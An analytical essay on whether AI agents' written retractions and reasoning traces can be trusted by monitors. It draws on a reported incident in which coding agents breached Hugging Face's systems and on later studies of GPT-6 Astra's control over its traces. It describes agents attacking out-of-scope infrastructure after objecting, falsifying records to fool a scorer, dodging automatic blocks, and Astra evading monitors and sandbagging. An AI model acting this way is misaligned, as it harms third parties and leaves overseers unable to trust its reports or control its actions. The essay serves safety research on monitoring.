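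The agents' earlier actions support the emphasis on the scorer. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. An agent that can already compute the answer has little reason to steal it, but it has reason to learn how to get it accepted. OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which would have been the natural guess without the traces and messages.

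METR also took 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had posted them, so the investigators could compare an agent's reasoning with what it told other agents and what it did. Some agents acted on their words, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs and writing that the results would help others. This is hard to explain if talk of helping was only a habit of style. However, some of these agents had less to lose than it appears, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing.

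An agent's motive should also predict when it will abandon an idea. One agent that coordinated much of the research into cheating treated Hugging Face's servers as a possible route to the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to drop the idea when the agents it had assigned to investigate found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

### Agents that objected and joined anyway

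Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, but this finding comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't establish what share of the 700 attackers had recognised that the attack was out of scope.

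The objections rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. At most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

There were exceptions. One agent worked out that another was probably uploading malicious datasets, wrote that it should avoid this, and decided not to take part at all. Another agent obtained a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers, and wrote that it should hold off because of the ethical risks. As far as METR knows, it never used the key that way, but it kept using stolen credentials to explore the company's systems. In a third case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other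 agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked seems to have obeyed.

The second agent's retraction was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but it covered very little. A monitor that read "I should hold" as a general retreat would have wrongly predicted what the agent did next. In another trace, an agent wrote that it should stop using a third party's data, except perhaps to read it. So before checking whether an agent has kept to a retraction, an overseer must work out which actions are in F, and there may be fewer than the tone of the sentence suggests.

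Agents that deliberate about an action's permissibility and then fail to hold back pose a problem for both readings. On the intention reading, the agents may have represented the rule accurately while a different state controlled their actions. Recognising that an action is out of scope then does not indicate that an agent intends to avoid it, so a monitor has to check what the agent decides after it objects.

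On the token-policy reading, the agents wrote about scope because they had learned to, and acted in ways that training had rewarded. OpenAI's findings fit this well. During training, some agents had earned reward after breaking into infrastructure outside their task, and this kind of probing became more common over one of the runs that contributed to the research model. The exceptions fit less well, because in those cases the agents did hold back after objecting. But the exceptions are few, and Sol selected most of the passages that the investigators read, so they provide little evidence of how strongly the agents' objections were connected to what they did.

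The traces were still informative. The agent that wrote "We should continue" correctly stated what it would do, two sentences after its objection. A monitor that stopped reading at the objection would have wrongly predicted restraint. METR doesn't report how many agents wrote a full retraction, saying that they would not join, or how many of those joined later. Its transcripts are probably the best existing material for finding out.

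### Plans that came back

Agents sometimes kept to a revised plan. One agent had prepared an experiment that might have revealed how the scorer worked. Shortly before submitting its answer, it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result. It wrote "Don't" and deleted the script. An overseer could confirm this revision immediately because it led to a specific action. The revision also served the agent's own score, so the agent had little reason to reverse it.

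Another agent promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep the promise, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others. In its trace, the first agent calls the step irreversible, wavers, and then decides to go ahead, though METR isn't certain that it did. At least in the trace, pressure from the second agent was enough to undo the first agent's change of mind.

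Agents also sometimes lost parts of their history when the software containers they worked in reset and returned their memory to an earlier state. METR found one agent reasoning about messages it had written but did not remember sending. If that agent had given up a plan during the lost period, it could not have taken that into account in its later steps.

A retraction also applies only to the agent that wrote it. The agent that refused to join the attack had no visible effect on it. The agent that started the main message board later handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which took over the research. When hundreds of agents share work like this, an overseer can infer very little from one agent's change of mind about whether the plan is still active.

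Longer runs gave agents more opportunities to do things they weren't allowed to do. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to reach the message board. Tasks that had never been solved made up only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. An agent that renounces cheating early in a long, impossible task is therefore among the least likely to keep to that decision.

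### Falsified records and candid traces

An overseer needs a true record of an agent's action to compare it with the plan. Some agents falsified parts of their records to try to convince a scorer that they had used the intended vulnerability. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, and it expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some.

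Agents wrote openly in their traces that they wanted to fool the scorer, and noted when a false result appeared as planned. OpenAI also describes the models as highly explicit about these attempts. METR searched separately for agents that planned to manipulate their own traces and found no evidence of any. It isn't sure why. One possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, so the models may have learned not to worry about scorers reading them.

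This evidence over-represents candid agents, because they are the easiest to find. An agent that falsified its record and kept quiet about it would have been much harder to catch. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified records, and METR says it can't rule out subtler cases. But it argues that if agents had hidden tampering completely, there should also have been some partly successful attempts, and it saw none.

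OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about how far the tampering reached. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR says false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a model scoring the agents would have read the same kind of transcript. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log, but OpenAI doesn't say they do. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the traces and, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out, included essentially none in its own report.

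### Was anyone reading the traces at the time?

Apparently no monitor was reading these traces as the agents wrote them. OpenAI says it had focused its trace monitoring on internal coding work and less on research workloads like this one. It also says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI built or tuned at least part of this system after learning what to look for. METR didn't assess the claim because safeguards were outside its remit.

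An earlier alert might not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other systems, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later. The alert that led it to the attack came on July 19, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

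All three alerts came from tools that monitor systems and networks. The agents' traces might have made the first alert harder to dismiss if the agents were already writing that they knew they were out of bounds.

OpenAI has since extended trace monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also watching more closely which tools agents use and what they do. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. That is fast enough for an attack like this one but too slow for a single command. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters, but at one point an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky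 proposal before going ahead.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that trace monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. As an invented example, suppose a monitor reads a million runs, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would get about 1,095 alerts, about one in 12 of them real. At half an hour each, they would need almost 550 hours to review them.

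The objection is weaker when many agents misbehave together, because catching one of them can be enough. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each agent, it would have a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. The true figure would be lower, since copies of the same model tend to write similar things and the monitor would tend to miss them for the same reasons. Still, more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours, more than two days before the breach. Someone must also act on the alert, as June 27 showed.

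### Traces, actions or both

| What the agent does | Monitor reads only traces | Monitor reads only actions | Monitor reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes down a forbidden plan but hasn't acted | Can raise an early alarm | Has nothing to detect yet | Can raise an early alarm |
| Renounces a plan, then carries it out without writing about it | Is likely to be misled | Can see the action | Can see the action and the broken retraction |
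| Takes a harmful action that looks ordinary | Can detect it if the trace gives the purpose | Will often miss it | Can detect it if the trace gives the purpose |
| Falsifies the record of an action | Can detect it if the trace mentions it | May see only the false record | May notice that the trace and the record disagree |

In the coding study by Baker and colleagues, GPT-4o caught far more hacks when it read the agent's trace as well as its actions. One of their examples shows why. An agent judged that a real solution would be hard and considered making a verification function always return "true", which would satisfy the tests. Someone reading only the code might have taken such a function for a placeholder, but the agent had explained its purpose in the trace.

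The trace can also mislead a monitor that can see the agent's actions. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up for the investigators didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of Sol then suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A monitor with this tendency might accept a retraction too readily, so it may be worth having a second monitor judge the actions without seeing the trace.

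Reviewing an action before it happens avoids checking too late. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model examines any command that needs special permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate. The experiments also couldn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, and METR found that the agents often looked for a way around any automatic check that blocked their next step.

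### Alert, pause or permit

A retraction alone can justify an alert, because it shows that the agent was considering something forbidden, and the overseer can review one more transcript with little effort. If retractions are common in harmless runs, the overseer can give these alerts low priority.

A revision alone rarely justifies pausing an agent, because the agent has just written that it won't take the action it was considering. The reason to pause comes from what the agent does next. If a coding agent decides against editing the tests and its next command opens the test file for writing, the overseer should hold that command until someone has looked at it.

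Permission is where a mistaken retraction does the most damage. Suppose a pause costs C, a harmful action costs L, and the chance that the agent will take that action is p. Permitting the agent to continue is the cheaper choice only if

p × L < C, or L/C < 1/p.

In the earlier invented example, the chance of a hack after a retraction was 2.4% when retractions were good evidence and 20% when they were no evidence. At 2.4%, the overseer could let the agent continue only if the harm would be less than about 42 times as bad as a pause. At 20%, the limit falls to five times. A spoiled test file may well fall below both limits. An attack on another company almost certainly exceeds both, so no retraction should be enough to permit an action that could lead to one. Even for small harms, the overseer needs a value of p measured on tasks of similar length and difficulty, which a retraction can't provide.

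An overseer can, however, use a retraction to decide which permissions to remove. Once the coding agent has written that it will leave the tests alone, the developer can make the test files read-only for the rest of the run. The restriction won't interfere with the agent's work if it keeps to its plan. If the agent tries to edit the tests anyway, the edit will fail and leave a record that doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

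## Are traces becoming less informative in newer models?

A model that could control its trace at will could write or omit a retraction regardless of what it had decided to do. Trace controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should look like. It was low in early 2026 but has since risen sharply in OpenAI's models, whose traces have also become shorter.

### How well can models control their traces?

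OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test called CoT-Control. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding a keyword, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

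OpenAI tested how well 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning traces. No current frontier model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, and that the models did much better when the instructions applied to their final output (37.8% to 69.3%). Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten.

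GPT-5.2 failed one attempt to avoid the word "XOR". It wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then, according to The Decoder, used the word four more times. The "oops" was accurate, so the model had registered both the rule and its mistake, but this did not stop it from breaking the rule again.

OpenAI considered the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its trace probably can't keep a plan out of it either. It also warned that a model's ability to follow a user's instruction is only an indirect measure of whether it could mislead a monitor for its own reasons.

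The scores may also have been low for a reason that has little to do with hiding plans. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, so instructions to write in capitals or number each sentence usually failed at the first word. Blocking the usual openings raised average compliance from 8% to 25% for Qwen and from 3% to 23% for OLMo. A retraction comes later in the trace, where a fixed opening doesn't interfere, so the March test may have underestimated how freely models could write one.

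GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has much more control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with two earlier models and includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI):

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that follow the instruction (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that follow the instruction (UK AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
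| Time horizon in mathematics without a trace (UK AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because long traces are harder to control, and Astra's tend to be short. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. The time horizon is how long a problem would take a human if the model solves problems of that length with a 50% success rate. UK AISI warns that Astra's time horizon may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

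In one example, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. Astra may not have needed written reasoning, since the question only required recall, but nothing in its trace would have helped a monitor predict the answer.

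A model with this much control could probably write "that would be cheating" on request, whatever it was about to do. OpenAI didn't test this, and the results don't show that Astra writes false retractions when nobody asks for them.

### Does more control make traces less useful?

A model could mislead a monitor by leaving out an admission or by adding a false retraction. Van Deventer and colleagues found that leaving things out and adding them seem to be partly separate abilities. Across 12 models, those good at adding markers to sentences or changing the style of a trace were often no better, and sometimes worse, at avoiding a word or the first person.

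The researchers also compared each kind of control with scores on six of the monitorability evaluations by Guan and colleagues. The clearest contrast was on physics problems, where a monitor had to identify the steps the model used. Models that were better at adding text or changing its style tended to have more monitorable traces, with rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at avoiding a word or the first person tended to have less monitorable traces, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37 respectively. Patterns on other evaluations were weaker or mixed.

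These figures are weak evidence. With 12 models, a rank correlation has to be at least about 0.59 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test, and neither negative figure does. The study also computed 48 such correlations, and two or three would be expected to pass by chance. Van Deventer and colleagues call the associations descriptive and do not claim that control affects monitorability.

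The tests also don't measure whether a model can invent a believable retraction. Numbering every sentence is a very different task, and a model can avoid the word "cheat" while still describing the cheating. A high controllability score is therefore a reason to test a model's retractions directly, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### Astra's traces in ordinary tests

OpenAI ran the evaluations by Guan and colleagues on Astra without asking it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the traces did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which were more often empty or nearly empty and often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more.

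In two tests, Astra's traces did not show what had influenced its answers. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted the answers, but the traces contained what looked like independent reasons for them.

On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often presented the same workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI says Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate. It would still make retractions rarer, because a model that has described a hack as normal work has nothing to retract.

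On the same tasks, the monitor sometimes misjudged a real change of mind. At longer trace lengths, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol, but OpenAI doesn't regard this as a real improvement. The monitor wrongly flagged some honest Sol runs, partly because their traces contained hacks that Sol had tried and then reverted. A model that wrote less about such attempts would have avoided these false alarms without behaving any better.

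Astra's traces also seem to contain fewer alternatives. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) extracted reasoning that commercial providers normally hide and compared several frontier models. Astra's traces were the shortest and least repetitive, and were more direct, with less branching. Astra used the same range of reasoning operations as models that wrote much more, but often did routine steps without writing them down.

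OpenAI argues that Astra's behaviour has improved even as its traces have become less informative. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. But if the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's violations than of Sol's, the real drop could be smaller. The monitor is less likely to miss violations that are obvious from the actions alone, and a monitor that read only actions scored higher with Astra than with Sol. Part of that advantage came from a test in which Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

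As in the Hugging Face attack, a model that wrote about a limit did not always respect it. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. In runs chosen because they were likely to lead Astra outside the scope of its task, it considered that scope in every trace but still often attacked targets outside it. Because all of these traces mentioned the scope, a monitor couldn't use the mention to tell which runs would include such attacks. Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, so it may behave differently in a real one.

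### What Astra could hide when told to

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra escaped trace-only monitors much more often than Sol did, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without being reliably detected. In one test, Astra revealed less even when OpenAI told it only that a monitor would read its trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests with instructions to evade monitoring. The decline in ordinary tests, however, didn't depend on such instructions.

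Astra could not hide reasoning that it had to write down. OpenAI gave it a software task and a mathematics problem to solve in secret, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor checking for irrelevant mathematics detected the work every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that doesn't require written reasoning.

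The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because notes can help with misconduct without being incriminating. A coding agent might list the tests' inputs and expected results, as an honest agent would when looking for a bug, and then use the list to hard-code the answers. Its trace would contain the reasoning it needed but no mention of cheating. The secret mathematics was easier to spot because it had nothing to do with the software task.

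Models can also do a growing amount of work without a trace. UK AISI estimates that, without writing anything down, Astra can solve mathematics problems about nine times as long as those Sol can solve. Korbak and colleagues' argument that difficult misbehaviour needs written reasoning may still hold, but misbehaviour now has to be more difficult before it needs written reasoning.

The trend seems to continue with GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, though monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

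Adding the trace can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full traces. OpenAI doesn't say how many records there were or why the monitor did worse with the traces. UK AISI notes that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. The monitor may also have adopted the agent's point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's investigation.

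### Why did Astra's traces become less informative?

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less text to recover from them, and one that can do more within its activations needs to write less. OpenAI found that trace controllability has risen together with models' ability to answer without a trace. It is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of traces took place, and "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in controllability.

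Others suspect that the architecture is making traces less informative. The technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, passing its activations through some of the same layers more than once before it writes a token. This allows more computation between tokens. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that developers might scale up the technique until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline in monitorability has other causes.

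Critics have also proposed that newer models learn about trace monitoring from their training data, since the internet now contains many descriptions of it. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility in its explanation of the increase in controllability. The idea has some experimental support. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), cited by Van Deventer and colleagues, found that training on documents about monitoring can make traces less revealing, and that a model's controllability helps predict this effect.

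A fourth possible explanation is indirect training pressure, which Pachocki partly accepts. He points out that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train on from the text they try to leave alone. This could cause feedback spillover even if no grader ever read a trace, though OpenAI has accidentally graded some earlier models' traces.

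In the March study, reinforcement learning made a model less able to control its trace, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. The capability explanation doesn't by itself account for this difference. Capability could still be responsible if training affects strong models differently, but OpenAI could also have changed something about the training.

A change introduced only in Astra can't explain the whole trend either. The odds that a trace of 750 to 1,250 tokens would follow its instruction rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Most of the increase in percentage points came in the second step, but the increase in odds was at least as large in the first.

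The correlation between controllability and performance without a trace doesn't settle the dispute, because greater capability and recurrent depth would both improve that performance. OpenAI would have to train otherwise similar models with and without recurrent depth to separate the two effects. The cause matters because developers can avoid an architecture or change their training data, but if capability is the main cause, every company that builds stronger models will face the same problem.

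The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, who says trace monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and has "no good substitute now". OpenAI says it will not let monitorability fall further than some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

### What looped models suggest about recurrent depth

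Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the architectural explanation on open models that use a strong form of recurrent depth. If a looped model applies the same stack of L layers T times, its effective depth is

L_eff = L × T.

One of the researchers' models, Ouro-2.6B, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. The researchers could change the number of passes without retraining the model. They gave it questions with a cue, such as a user's guess at the answer, and checked whether the trace acknowledged using the cue.

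When instructed to conceal the cue, the models became less monitorable with more loops on three of eight kinds of task. Going from four loops to eight reduced the 1.4-billion-parameter version's monitorability score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Trace scores stayed fairly stable on the other five kinds of task. Differences in accuracy or response length did not fully explain the drops.

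Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. That comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training. Together, the results make it plausible that recurrent depth could reduce monitorability, but they provide little evidence about how much it did so in Astra, which is far larger and, according to Pachocki, uses little extra depth.

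### Changes of mind that never reach the trace

Looped models can also revise an answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons by running a block of layers repeatedly on its own activations. At each step i, the block R updates the hidden state, and the model's final layers C can turn that state into a probability for each possible answer:

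h_i = R(h_{i−1}), p_i = softmax(C(h_i)).

Huginn was trained with varying numbers of steps, so p_i is the prediction it would output if it stopped at step i. That makes p_i more direct evidence than a probe's estimate.

Cui and Ye ran a model for 30 steps on each of 260 questions, with the four options in many different orders. They counted a switch when one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different answer later did the same and became the final one. The model switched in 32% of instances. On a question about how biologists classify starfish, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". A reader of its output would see only the final answer.

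The model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of the switches and ended on the correct answer in 52%. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in instances with a switch and conclude that revising made the model more accurate. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two groups may contain different questions. Their breakdown of abandoned answers also adds up to 100% across the three wrong options, so either the model never gave up a correct answer, which would be remarkable, or the breakdown omits those cases.

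Huginn is also a weak model. Wang and colleagues tried to use it in their study and found that it had limited reasoning ability and rarely made meaningful use of cues. The 32% figure still shows that a model can reverse a stable preference without producing any text, but it is not an estimate of how often frontier models do so.

Text diffusion models revise their text as they write it, but the finished text doesn't show the revisions. A diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and improves the whole block over several steps rather than writing one token after another, so it can change an early word after working out a later one. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked Google's DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before its reasoning. By the fourth step, its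 leading answer was 9, which is right only if 400 counts. Over the next three steps, it completed the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. The finished text didn't include the 9 or a "wait" to mark the change.

In another example, DiffusionGemma continued a number sequence in which it had to replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the digit first, used it to calculate later terms, and then overwrote it, so the final text did not show a digit that was necessary for the result.

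People may still be able to read these hidden drafts. Engels and colleagues measured opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between states that people can interpret. DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on, if nobody can interpret the states between steps, but only 1.1 times if people can. They could reduce the information passed between steps to a few likely tokens without hurting performance, and most of those tokens were guesses at the final text. A developer who saved the drafts could therefore recover many of the revisions.

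On Guan and colleagues' evaluations, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, even though the monitor saw only the finished text. This may be partly because the model writes long answers as a sequence of canvases, so much of its reasoning still passes through finished text. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved in the one available test for misconduct, so the comparison contained no usable cases of it. Engels and colleagues caution that different training, such as much more reinforcement learning, could make future diffusion models harder to read.

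### Why a missing "wait" says little

Suppose a model changes its mind in a share c of runs and writes a revision in a share v of those runs. If it never writes one without a real change, the chance that it changed its mind in a run with no visible revision is

P(changed | no revision) = c(1 − v) / (1 − cv).

Suppose c, the chance that the model changed its mind, is 32%, a figure borrowed from Huginn only for illustration. If the model writes down nine in ten of its changes, a trace with no revision leaves a 4% chance that one occurred. If it writes down half, the chance is 19%, and if it writes down one in ten, the chance is 30%, almost the same as before reading the trace. Models also write "wait" out of habit when nothing has changed, which makes its absence even less informative.

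Shorter traces probably lower v, so the absence of revisions means less in a model like Astra than in one that writes at length. Their absence can't show that the model was certain from the start or that it never considered an alternative. If the coding agent's trace mentions only the bug, the agent may never have thought of editing the tests, may have thought of it and dropped the idea, or may have decided to do it.

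Developers can look for some of these changes outside the trace. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring now starts with probes on the model's activations. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the whole transcript. The article doesn't report how often the probes raise false alarms or whether they can detect a change of plan that the model never writes down.
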